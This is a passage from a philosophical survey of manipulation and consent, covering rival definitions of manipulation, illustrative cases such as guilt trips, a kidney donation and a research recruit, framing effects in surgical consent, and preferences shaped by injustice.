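Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence account wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator. If a car salesman slyly appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that no manipulation took place, although the salesman behaved just as he would have if the trick had worked. This argument is weaker than the examples, because we can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, just as a liar fails to deceive someone who doesn't believe him. The guilt trip is a more serious problem for the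 account because Mike succeeds without hiding anything.

Joseph Raz's account is broader. He says that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could mean that the manipulator brings something non-rational into the target's thinking, whether or not the target notices. That would cover Janice's guilt, but also a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, which may frighten smokers without telling them anything new. Cohen points out that we influence people in non-rational ways all the time, for example by smiling at a clerk when we want good service.

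We could avoid this result by treating some emotional responses as rational. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a frightening picture of the disease need not pervert anyone's thinking. But we would then need a way to distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from other ones, which the account was supposed to provide.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator need not bypass or subvert reason. One of his examples is a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The politician doesn't bypass their reason, because he relies on them to infer that he shares their values. He does mislead them, which might count as subverting their reason, so Gorin adds a case in which nobody reasons badly. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living if there were no God.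 His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped. Gorin thinks James manipulates Jacques, although Jacques acts rationally given what he believes and values. Gorin makes a similar point about a politician who gives voters good arguments for a cause she doesn't care about.

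In later work, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The target can still reason well. James chose his arguments because they would lead to Jacques's death, and would presumably have chosen others if they had been more likely to work.

Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulators make use of a person's ability to respond to reasons, but he thinks they turn it against her. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, uses insinuation to persuade Othello that his faithful wife, Desdemona, is having an affair, and plants her handkerchief as false evidence. Othello is trying to respond to the evidence, and Iago uses this to lead him to murder her.

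The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's need to say which reasons matter. If Jacques's reasons depend on his own beliefs and values, he responded to them well, and Renzo's account does not explain why James's influence was manipulative. If Jacques had reason to go on living whatever he believed, James did lead him to respond badly to his reasons. But then we can't tell whether someone was manipulative until we know what the other person really had reason to do, and people often disagree about that.

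### Trickery

A second family of accounts treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A liar tricks someone into a false belief, and on these accounts a manipulator can also trick someone into a faulty desire or emotion. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone's levers away from those settings.

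Beliefs should be true, and we should pay attention to the ones that are relevant. A person who distracts someone with true but irrelevant facts is therefore manipulating her. Desires should match our beliefs about what we have most reason to do, so it is manipulative to tempt a person to do something she thinks she shouldn't. Emotions should fit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. Noggle imagines that Jill is worried about losing her job. Her partner Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because he knows she will give in more easily if she is anxious. Her anxiety may be justified, but it is irrelevant to that decision.

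This account explains well why influencing someone's emotions isn't always manipulative. If you describe starving children vividly so that your friend will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you are trying to move her closer to the ideal. The same technique would be manipulative if you thought it would make her care too much.

In Noggle's 1996 account, the ideal settings are the ones the influencer considers ideal. This makes manipulation similar to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is. It also means people can always tell whether they are acting manipulatively, which they need to be able to do if we are going to tell them not to. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate, though he may be doing something worse.

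Janice's case shows a problem with this choice. In Barnhill's description, her father, Mike, thinks that she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Noggle's early account therefore implies that Mike doesn't act manipulatively, however excessive her guilt is. But it would be odd if Janice had to find out what Mike believes about the duties of daughters before she could complain of a guilt trip.

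Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. This definition does not mention the influencer's standards, so we can ask directly whether Janice's guilt was excessive and whether giving in to it was bad for her. But manipulation can be good for its target. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and to stop her, Irving exaggerates how disappointed her friends would be. This seems manipulative even though it helps her. Barnhill could reply that being moved by exaggerations is typically against our interests, even if it isn't in this case.

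Trickery accounts have the most difficulty with pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, she has no false belief, and her worry is hardly inappropriate. Noggle's early account can explain some milder cases. A man who sulks because it is his friend's turn to choose the restaurant may be trying to get her to give his preference more weight than it deserves. Joan's surgeon may similarly want her own disappointment to count for more than it should in a decision about Joan's heart. But someone who nags may just want the other person to get tired of saying no, without hoping that she will overrate anything.

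### Pressure

On a third kind of account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 history of informed consent. They imagine a patient whose doctor makes clear that she will be upset if he doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but he is intimidated and wants a better relationship with her, so he agrees. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. They place cases like his between persuasion and coercion, and count them as manipulation.

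Michael Kligman and Charles Culver classify influence as coercion rather than manipulation when it uses incentives so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. They add that a manipulator deliberately puts pressure on whatever he thinks will move the other person, and no longer tries in good faith to convince her.

This approach explains nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are the cases hardest to explain as trickery. But it can't explain Iago, who doesn't pressure Othello to believe him, so most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

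Even this claim seems too broad, because people often put open pressure on each other without manipulating anyone. Uncool, for example, drives a hard bargain when he threatens the club owner with a boycott, but he doesn't manipulate her. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, suggested that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at some supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. The doctor who plays on her patient's timidity meets this condition, but Uncool does not, because any sensible business owner would care about losing $1,000.

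### Five cases compared

The table compares how the three approaches classify five kinds of influence. It divides the first approach into hidden influence and non-rational influence because the two give such different results. The second column shows how most people would probably judge each kind.

| Influence | Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Trickery | Pressure |
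|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they cause a desire that the person has no reason to have | No |
| Guilt trips | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| Nagging | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Graphic health warnings | No | No | Yes | No, if the fear fits the danger | No |
| Dressing up for an interview | No | No | Yes | No, unless it is meant to mislead | No |

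Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out some cases, and defining it as non-rational influence includes some that aren't manipulation. Trickery and pressure each miss a case when used as the only criterion, but accepting either one classifies every row of the table correctly. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Patricia Greenspan suggests instead that it combines elements of both, but this seems too strict, since Iago uses only trickery and the teenager who wants a phone uses only pressure.

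The "either/or" definition fits our judgments well, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two very different things. It is like defining a single offence as "burglary or libel". There may be no deeper explanation, but it is worth looking for one.

### Manipulation as causing mistakes

Noggle offers an explanation in a more recent paper, *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against her own judgment about what is best to do. A mother might judge that her son shouldn't have a new phone, and then buy him one because she can't face another evening of nagging. Unlike Othello, who is mistaken in what he believes and feels, she is mistaken in what she chooses.

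In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle develops this into the Mistake Account, which holds that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. He restated it in 2026 for a debate with Cohen in the Journal of Practical Ethics. De Marco and Davies introduce the debate in a piece also titled *Manipulation*. The account explains why health warnings aren't normally manipulative, since a smoker who becomes frightened of cancer isn't making a mistake. It also explains why Uncool's boycott isn't manipulative, since the club owner gives in because she correctly thinks she will lose less that way.

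Cohen doubts, with good reason, that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that pressure often gives people a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. Carola may think, correctly, that it is better to eat a bad lunch than to let her husband hurt himself. If she eats it for that reason, she has made no mistake, yet Mark seems to have manipulated her. The same may be true of the mother, if a quiet evening matters more to her than the price of a phone.

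Noggle could reply that Mark is coercing Carola. This is plausible, because he attaches a penalty to her refusal, and she can complain about that just as she could if he had threatened to hurt her. The reply is less plausible for the nagging teenager, who threatens only to go on asking. Noggle would have to say that the teenager manipulates her mother if the mother gives in against her better judgment, but not if she decides that peace is worth the money. That distinction is surprising, though perhaps not absurd. In the second case, the teenager has only made refusing more unpleasant, as Uncool did.

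### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk thinks we should look at what manipulators fail to care about, not at what they do to their targets. In his definition, one person aims to manipulate another if and only if:

1. he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by using a certain method
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

A manipulator may care whether his target has good reasons to do what he wants. For example, a parent who tricks a child into eating vegetables knows that they are good for her. This is still manipulation, because he chose the trick to get her to eat them and would have chosen it even if it had done nothing to show her why she should. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022) compares manipulators to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true,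 unlike liars, who try to make someone believe something false.

This account covers a wide range of cases. Iago does not care whether Othello sees any real reason to be jealous. James uses good arguments, but only because they will kill Jacques. Mike may sincerely believe that Janice has reason to stay home, but Klenk can still say that Mike manipulates her if Mike chose to use guilt because it works.

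But the definition also seems to cover the job applicant, who chooses his suit to impress the interviewer and not to reveal any reason to hire him. Klenk can accept this, because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition and suspects it is often permissible, as when parents manipulate young children. We would then also need to explain when carelessness about reasons is wrong.

The account also has trouble separating manipulation from coercion. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that a coercer does care about reasons, because he relies on his victim to see that his threat gives her a good reason to comply. Yet Mark relies on Carola in the same way, and Klenk counts him as a manipulator. Klenk could say that only the reasons Carola had before the threat are relevant, such as whether the food is any good. But a robber doesn't care what reasons his victim had before the threat either, so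 he would also be a manipulator.

### Giving up the definition

Cohen thinks these difficulties arise because manipulation has no definition. He argues that it is a cluster concept, meaning that examples of it resemble each other in various ways without all sharing any one feature. A metaphor connects these examples. When we call an influence manipulative, we see the manipulator as operating a person as if she were a machine.

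The metaphor fits an influence better when the influence has more of the following features, or has them more strongly. The manipulator may intend to work the person like a mechanism, get inside her head, exploit her psychological weaknesses, or hide what he is doing. The influence may have effects on her that she doesn't want, or be unlike what we would expect in the situation. There is no sharp boundary between influences with most of these features, such as subliminal advertising, and those with very few, such as wearing a suit to an interview, which Cohen notes we would normally call "dressing appropriately".

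This explains why philosophers keep finding counterexamples to each other's definitions, and why we hesitate over cases like the nagging teenager. But Cohen's concept is so broad that it includes a lot of harmless tact, such as soothing an insecure person to make a conversation easier. He concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad, so on his view, knowing that an influence was manipulative does little to show whether it was wrong.

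Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes, we should identify the feature of an influence that makes us want to call it manipulative, and then ask whether that feature is a problem. We can do this whether or not Cohen is right, and it seems the best way to approach consent. In Joan's case, it matters whether the surgeon's sigh gave her a false idea of what the surgeon would do, made the surgeon's feelings seem more important than they were, or simply made it unpleasant to say no. We can ask whether each of these would invalidate her consent without first settling whether they are all manipulation.

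### Whether manipulation requires an intention

Marcia Baron observes that it would sound odd to apologise by saying, "I'm sorry I manipulated you, but I didn't realise I was doing it." The apology sounds odd because it suggests that people can manipulate each other by accident. Most accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, but they disagree about what.

Noggle's 1996 account has the most demanding requirement, since the manipulator must be trying to lead the other person away from what the manipulator considers ideal. Renzo's account requires the manipulator to intend that the other person respond badly to her reasons, and Gorin's requires a deliberate failure to track reasons. These conditions are hard to apply to a child who throws a tantrum to get sweets, because she probably has no view about how her parents ought to respond to reasons.

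Baron and Klenk require less. For Baron, a manipulator need only aim to get another person to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and he need not be aware that this is his aim. Klenk requires a similar aim, together with a lack of concern about revealing reasons. Kate Manne goes further and argues that people can manipulate without consciously intending to. In her example, a woman sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and it seems right to call this manipulative, although she doesn't consciously intend that effect.

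Some accounts of manipulation may not require intention. Klenk notes that if manipulation is simply hidden influence, someone could manipulate another person without meaning to. The Mistake Account is harder to classify, because Noggle's earlier version describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, which implies an intention, but an influence could work by inducing mistakes even if nobody meant it to. Cohen thinks an intention to operate someone like a machine makes an influence more clearly manipulative but isn't essential.

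The question has become more important because software, including AI, now influences people in ways its designers did not plan. Suppose a shopping website automatically tests thousands of messages, keeps the ones that sell most, and ends up with messages that make customers feel ashamed to leave without buying. If a salesman had chosen those messages, we would call him manipulative. Some philosophers say the software manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent this, even though they didn't intend to shame anyone.

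Klenk (2022) deals with such cases by distinguishing between acting manipulatively, which depends on the agent's attitude, and being manipulated, which depends on how a person came to think or act as she did. If Iago had been a robot, Othello's jealousy would still have been a product of manipulation. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. If a bad dream had made Othello jealous, that would have been a misfortune but not manipulation.

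The proposal is too broad unless Klenk can say what "the right way" is, because an injustice also explains why a robber's victim hands over her purse, though she has not been manipulated. But the distinction is still useful, for example in Janice's case. If Mike sincerely thought her guilt was appropriate and would help her see why she should stay at home, he may not have acted manipulatively. Janice could still have been manipulated if she cancelled her trip because of guilt she had no good reason to feel.

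## When manipulation defeats consent

Mike may have manipulated Janice into cancelling her trip, but she didn't give him permission to do anything. Other people use manipulation to get permission, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many medical ethicists think this invalidates the consent. Yet shops play cheerful music and people wear scent on first dates, and hardly anyone thinks the purchases and kisses that follow are non-consensual. Saying that these influences aren't manipulation wouldn't tell us which influences do invalidate consent.

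Suppose a shop assistant tells Leo that he has a good eye for clothes. She means it, but she says it because customers spend more after a compliment. Leo is flattered and buys a $300 coat that he would otherwise have left on the rail.

Daniel's brother Tom needs a kidney. Daniel is a match but doesn't want to donate. For weeks Tom reminds him of everything he gave up for Daniel when they were boys, and tells him that refusing would be no better than murder. Daniel comes to believe this and signs the form.

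Rosa is a lonely widow. A researcher asks her to join a drug trial that won't benefit her, and explains the risks accurately. But the researcher also brings her tea, asks about her grandchildren and says how disappointed the team would be to lose her. Rosa joins because she doesn't want to let the researcher down.

### Where the threshold might lie

An influence can change a person's answer without invalidating their consent. If every influence that did so invalidated consent, all three agreements would be invalid, including the sale of the coat, and so would many others that involve no manipulation. In an example from *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, a waiter mentions the salad special, and a customer orders it. She would have ordered the steak special if he had mentioned that instead, but it would be very odd for him to refuse to bring the salad for that reason.

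Manipulation seems to invalidate consent only if it makes a difference to the person's decision, though that alone isn't enough. If Leo had already decided to buy the coat, the compliment couldn't have invalidated the sale, just as a threat doesn't invalidate consent that someone would have given anyway.

Perhaps the influence must also be hard to resist. Leo could easily have thanked the assistant and left, while Daniel had to face his brother's reproaches for weeks. Rosa's case depends on how lonely she is. Woodward (2019), discussing pregnant women with HIV enrolled in a clinical trial, argues that illness and pregnancy can wear down a person's self-control and make her easier to manipulate than other volunteers.

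But legitimate influences can be hard to resist too. Suppose Tom had said nothing, and Daniel had agreed after watching him on dialysis. Daniel might have found it impossible to refuse, but his consent would have been valid because he was responding to his brother's illness. Other influences work only because most people don't notice them, and anyone who does can easily resist.

We could ask instead whether the influence left the person unable to weigh a relevant reason. Daniel might feel so guilty that he can't give any weight to the risk to his own health, even though he could describe it accurately. His consent would then be invalid, but only because he was no longer competent to make this decision. It wouldn't matter whether Tom or a strict upbringing had caused the guilt. Chwang gives a similar example in *Consent's Been Framed*, in which a man exploits a drunk woman's agreeable mood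 to have sex with her. Her consent is invalid, although he has neither threatened nor deceived her.

Few manipulators have such a strong effect. Leo could still think about the price of the coat, and Rosa could still think about the risks of the trial. This test therefore can't explain how manipulation might invalidate the consent of someone who can still think clearly.

The remaining possibility is that manipulation invalidates consent when it gives the person a legitimate complaint. Dougherty's Complaint Principle covers only penalties for refusing, but we could extend it to anyone who agreed because of an influence the other party should not have used. Leo has little to complain about, since shoppers expect compliments and can allow for them. Daniel can complain that Tom made him feel like a murderer for hesitating over an operation he had no duty to undergo, but he could not have complained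 if Tom had only said he was afraid of dying. Rosa can complain that the researcher used her loneliness to fill a place in a trial.

### Recruiting research volunteers

The complaint test fits our reactions to how the three people were treated, but it may imply that too much consent is invalid. If Rosa's consent is invalid, the researchers wrong her whenever they take her blood, much as they would if she had never agreed. That seems too harsh, since they told her the truth about the trial and would have let her refuse.

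Mandava and Millum discussed this kind of recruitment in a 2013 paper on how researchers can use knowledge of how people make decisions to get them to enrol in studies. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* cites their paper to support the view that manipulation does not undermine consent. DeGrazia and Millum later took the same view. On this view, the researcher wrongs Rosa by playing on her loneliness, but the team may still take her blood. The wrong is harder to justify than it was for the cancer patient who agreed to chemotherapy to please a young doctor, because the trial's benefits go to other people.

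This view seems to conflict with Bromwich and Millum's claim that lies invalidate consent because they are a form of illegitimate control. The researcher also controls Rosa's decision, and if she shouldn't exploit Rosa's loneliness, her control looks illegitimate too.

The best reply is that Rosa had everything a volunteer is entitled to when she decided. She knew the risks and could refuse without penalty. A surgeon who lies withholds information the patient has a right to, and one who threatens removes an option. The researcher only gave Rosa an extra motive for agreeing.

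That reply fails if the researcher lets Rosa believe that the visits and the tea will stop unless she joins. If they would stop, the researcher may be attaching an improper penalty to refusal, and if they would not, she is deceiving Rosa about the consequences of refusing.

Daniel's case is closer to deception than it first appears. He is entitled to keep his kidney, and if Tom knows this but persuades him otherwise, Tom is hiding the fact that Daniel may refuse. That fact matters at least as much as a medical risk. Daniel's consent therefore seems invalid for the same reason a patient's consent is invalid when her surgeon lies to her, even if Daniel can still weigh the medical risks well.

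### "90% survival" and "10% mortality"

Manipulation is harder to assess when the person has all the facts and nobody has pressured her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a subtle influence that steers people's choices without coercing them, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. A surgeon can nudge a patient through word choice. Suppose a surgeon tells Joan that 90% of patients survive her operation, and Joan agrees to it. Because of a framing effect, she would have refused if the surgeon had said that 10% die.

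Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that consent of this kind is invalid, so it does not settle whether the surgeon may operate. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* sets out his reasoning. Both descriptions of the operation are accurate and morally relevant, and both give Joan the same information. She has consented under one description, which suggests that she has waived her right not to be cut open, but she would refuse under the other, which suggests that she has kept it. Hanna thinks we have no good reason to let the first description decide the matter, since it is hard to believe that so much could depend on how the surgeon happened to phrase the question. More tentatively, he suggests that consent may never have moral force of its own.

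But Joan agreed, and being disposed to refuse is not the same as refusing. Nearly everyone who agrees to something would have refused if the conversation had gone slightly differently. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* therefore denies that a tendency to choose differently under equivalent descriptions is enough to invalidate consent.

We could restate Hanna's argument as the claim that consent is invalid if it depends on something that ought to be irrelevant to the decision. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* objects that this comes close to letting us ignore people's consent when they are being irrational. Competent adults normally have a right to make decisions for bad reasons.

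Chwang takes a middle position by comparing framing with ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how dangerous cycling is, even if she wouldn't have bought it had she known. But a patient's consent to surgery may well be invalid if her doctor didn't tell her about the risks. Chwang suggests that the cases differ because medical decisions usually matter more, and because patients can't easily find and assess the information themselves, while doctors can reasonably be expected to have it.

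He thinks both reasons apply equally to framing. A patient whose answer depends on the wording isn't making a consistent choice, which matters more when the stakes are high. Doctors may not know much about the psychology of framing, but someone on the medical team should. He concludes that if ignorance invalidates consent in medicine, framing effects do too. A bicycle seller, however, may still say that 90% of riders are satisfied.

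One objection is that the wording might change what a patient values. Hearing the word "survival" might make her more willing to take risks, so each answer would be reasonable given what she values at the time. Chwang replies that it is irrational for someone's values to change just because of the wording.

Shlomo Cohen, who thinks much manipulation is harmless, defends the surgeon by arguing that consent requirements exist to prevent coercion and deception, and that framing is neither. Chwang answers that this assumes what Cohen needs to prove. The man who exploits the drunk woman doesn't coerce or deceive her either.

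*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* denies that medicine is special in this way. Buying a house also involves high stakes and an estate agent who knows much more than the customer, yet we think the sale is valid even if the agent chose flattering figures. That is true, but everyone knows that an estate agent is trying to sell a house. Joan relies on her surgeon for advice, much as Diego relied on the osteopath to warn him of dangers.

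### Repairing the consent

If framing does threaten Joan's consent, the surgeon needs some way to remove the threat. Chwang rejects three suggestions before offering his own.

- The surgeon could ask whether Joan would have agreed if she had been immune to framing effects. But this is very hard to find out, and we want her actual consent, just as we aren't satisfied that an uninformed patient would have agreed if someone had told her the risks.
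- The surgeon could give both figures. But she has to say one of them first, and Joan might agree to "90% survival, 10% mortality" and refuse "10% mortality, 90% survival".
- She could use a neutral format such as a pie chart. But the colours might affect Joan's answer, and there is no reason to think that a chart would reveal her real preference any better than words would.

Chwang's solution is debiasing, which means helping people give the same answer regardless of how a choice is worded. The surgeon could explain that people react differently to the two figures even though both figures mean the same thing. Chwang cites one study in which telling people to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects. In another, the effects disappeared from medical decisions when people used a short questionnaire to list each treatment's advantages and disadvantages and the information that had mattered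 most to them.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* casts doubt on whether this will work, quoting Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's view that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. Chwang suggests that if patients remain biased, a good-faith effort to explain the bias may be enough for valid consent. He compares them to research volunteers who still believe a study will benefit them after researchers have told them it won't. In those cases too, a good-faith effort to explain may be enough.

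This fallback is more plausible than his original claim, but it changes the explanation of what would make consent invalid. If a good-faith effort is enough, Joan's consent can be valid even though a different wording would still have changed her answer. If her consent were invalid, that would be because the surgeon failed to do what she owed Joan, not because the framing affected Joan's answer.

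### Whether the surgeon can avoid framing

Some defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon can't be blamed for choosing a frame, because she has to describe the odds somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the surgeon can't avoid influencing Joan non-rationally, but it doesn't follow that she may choose her words in order to do so.

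*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that the example shows only that we shouldn't nudge people into harm. If Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it in a way that hurts nobody or even helps. Likewise, if the surgeon's two frames are equally manipulative, their manipulativeness can't be a reason to prefer one of them, so she should choose the one that is better for her patient.

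This reply works best when the surgeon knows what the patient wants and only the wording keeps the patient from choosing it. But a sensible person in Joan's position could decide either way. The surgeon can't tell which frame is better for Joan without first deciding how much the risk of dying should matter to her, which is what Joan is supposed to decide.

Some of the surgeon's alternatives are less manipulative than others. She can, for example, give both figures, explain that people react to them differently, and ask Joan to write down what matters to her. The order of the figures might still affect Joan's answer, but the surgeon would not have chosen that order to influence her.

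If the surgeon does choose "90% survive" to get a signature, Joan has a legitimate complaint, but it is less clear that her consent is invalid. Unlike a patient whose surgeon lies about the death rate, she has the correct survival rate and can work out the death rate from it. Her position is more like Rosa's than Daniel's, and calling the operation an assault would exaggerate what the surgeon did. The case for invalidity would be stronger if Joan had said that percentages confuse her and the surgeon had taken advantage of this, because she might then not understand that one patient in ten dies.

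### Autonomy, disrespect and wrongdoing

Many people would say that manipulation is wrong in all these cases because it undermines autonomy. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, describe how easily this explanation extends from deception to seduction. In their example, Smith seduces Jones by falsely telling her that he loves her, and many philosophers influenced by Kant would say that he wrongs her by violating her autonomy.

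Sarah Buss challenged this explanation in a 2005 article. She argued that when manipulation and deceit deserve criticism, it isn't because they undermine the victim's autonomy, or even because the manipulator intends them to. A manipulated person still makes up her own mind based on how things seem to her. We all make decisions with incomplete information and under the influence of moods and attractions we didn't choose, so if this were enough to destroy autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

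Buss's argument is convincing if autonomy means the ability to govern one's own actions. Tom needs Daniel to use this ability, since Daniel has to decide for himself to sign. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* takes a similar view and distinguishes manipulation in a conversation from cult indoctrination, which changes much of what a person believes and wants. An influence such as a new partner's enticing cologne does not destroy autonomy, though indoctrination may well do so.

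Manipulation can even make someone more autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that gives her new career options and makes her better at questioning her own beliefs. If we still think the teacher should have used honest persuasion, the overall effect on the student's autonomy can't explain why. We could say the teacher briefly undermined the student's autonomy, but Buss would deny this too.

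If Buss is right that neither manipulation nor lies undermine autonomy, valid consent must require more than an autonomous decision, because some lies clearly invalidate consent. Manipulated consent may therefore be invalid even when the decision is autonomous.

Disrespect alone doesn't explain why manipulation invalidates consent, because a doctor who hides a risk that her patient has already read about shows disrespect without invalidating the patient's consent. Greenspan suggests that the problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. This describes the difference between Leo and Rosa well. Leo knows that shop assistants use compliments to sell coats, whereas Rosa doesn't know that the researcher's kindness is a recruiting technique. But Greenspan's suggestion leaves open whether the unfairness makes Rosa's consent invalid or only gives her something to complain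 about.

A more specific kind of wrongdoing is a better explanation. Except where someone can no longer weigh reasons at all, manipulation seems to invalidate consent when the manipulator gets it by depriving the person of something they were entitled to when deciding. Daniel was entitled to know that he could refuse. Rosa was entitled to know the risks and to be free to say no, and she had both. People who accept this explanation could still disagree, mainly about whether she was also entitled to a decision free of emotional exploitation. If she was, her consent is invalid too.

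### Preferences that injustice has shaped

The manipulators discussed so far each tried to influence a particular decision. Other influences shape what a person wants over many years, so that she readily agrees when someone asks.

Philosophers have discussed this mostly in terms of adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. In the standard example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he doesn't want them. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that someone who merely makes the best of bad options doesn't have an adaptive preference. A teenager who wants to compose but lacks the talent may sensibly choose philosophy over law. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would choose it even if she could be a great composer.

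Enoch's main case is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and may defend it. Enoch doesn't think the problem is what she prefers, because another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that didn't expect it of her. Her endorsement of the preference doesn't remove the problem, since it may only show how deep the oppression goes.

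He argues that her preference is less than fully autonomous because injustice towards her has shaped it. When she acts on it, she is not the author of her own life in the way that makes autonomy valuable. He thinks consent matters mainly because autonomy does, so consent based on such a preference has less force. The fox's preference doesn't have this defect, because nobody has wronged him. It would have the defect if he had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had put them out of reach.

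Enoch argues that injustice defeats consent only if it shapes the preference behind that consent in the right way. He imagines being kidnapped and locked for years in a room with a piano and little else, and coming to love playing it. The kidnapping caused this preference, but only by chance, so his love of the piano is still his own. He also allows that people can later make a preference their own, perhaps by understanding how they came to have it and endorsing it anyway.

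Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample. A gay man in a very homophobic society likes to solve his problems by himself, but he can't overcome the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them so much that he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but we would hesitate to say that acting on it is nonautonomous.

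Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's account is circular. A society might teach women to be fairly altruistic and men to be fairly self-centred, and then give them roles that satisfy those preferences. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether they are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. This is a serious problem for the account when a society matches preferences to roles so neatly. It is less serious in the case of the woman who goes hungry, because we can see that her society wrongs her without first deciding whether her preference is autonomous.

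### How the preference formed

In his 2026 article for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew argues that what matters is how unjust pressure produces a preference. He begins with a woman who offers a visitor an ornament from her bookshelf. She has extremely altruistic preferences because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Wanting what her family demanded was safer than pretending to want it, since she might slip up if she were only pretending. She sincerely wants the visitor to have the ornament, but Pettigrew thinks the visitor would still be wrong to take it.

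In Pettigrew's second case, a patient whose illness will leave her unable to work agrees to experimental surgery that might cure or kill her. All her life, books, films, schools and her parents have taught her that only productive lives have value, and this belief has become a preference about her own life. Pettigrew thinks her consent is also less than fully effective.

His third case is Holt, who never wanted children. Society penalises childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt agrees to have a child to avoid the penalties. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Holt once found imaginative play dull but now sees it as part of forming a bond, and sees correcting the child as a way of helping her discover who she wants to be. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would not have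 these preferences without the unjust pressure.

Holt's preferences changed through paying close attention to what being a parent is like. Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is vulgar and noisy, but comes to see her as "refreshingly simple" and "gay" after reflecting on her more carefully. Attention leaves people room to make up their own minds, whereas the threat of punishment leaves little because it makes some preferences too dangerous to have. A society that teaches only one view of a worthwhile life may leave its members free to think, but it doesn't give them the alternative ideas they need to think well.

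This explains the activist better than Enoch's account does. Oppression forced him to join the group, but he came to value working with others by doing it. It also separates two questions about Holt. Holt agreed to the first child in response to penalties, so the accounts of threats apply to that agreement, whereas the second agreement raises the question of how preferences form.

The mechanisms are harder to tell apart in real life. Holt's relatives might praise every sign of delight in the child and react coldly to any complaint of boredom. Holt would be attending to parenthood while also learning which feelings were safe to have. Holt would also have a strong motive to see parenthood in a good light, because having the child can't be undone. Applying Pettigrew's account would require knowing how much each mechanism contributed, and often nobody will know, including Holt.

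### Whether validity comes in degrees

Pettigrew thinks taking the ornament would be wrong, but perhaps less wrong than taking it without an offer. This suggests that consent can be partly valid, as Bajaj and Tomlin hold about consent under a third party's threat. Enoch's account also supports this idea, because he thinks a preference is less autonomous when the injustice behind it is more serious or did more to shape it.

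Degrees are more plausible here than in the tattoo case, where Victim knew exactly what she wanted given Coercer's threat. With the ornament, we are unsure how far the offer expresses what its owner wants, and that uncertainty has no sharp boundary.

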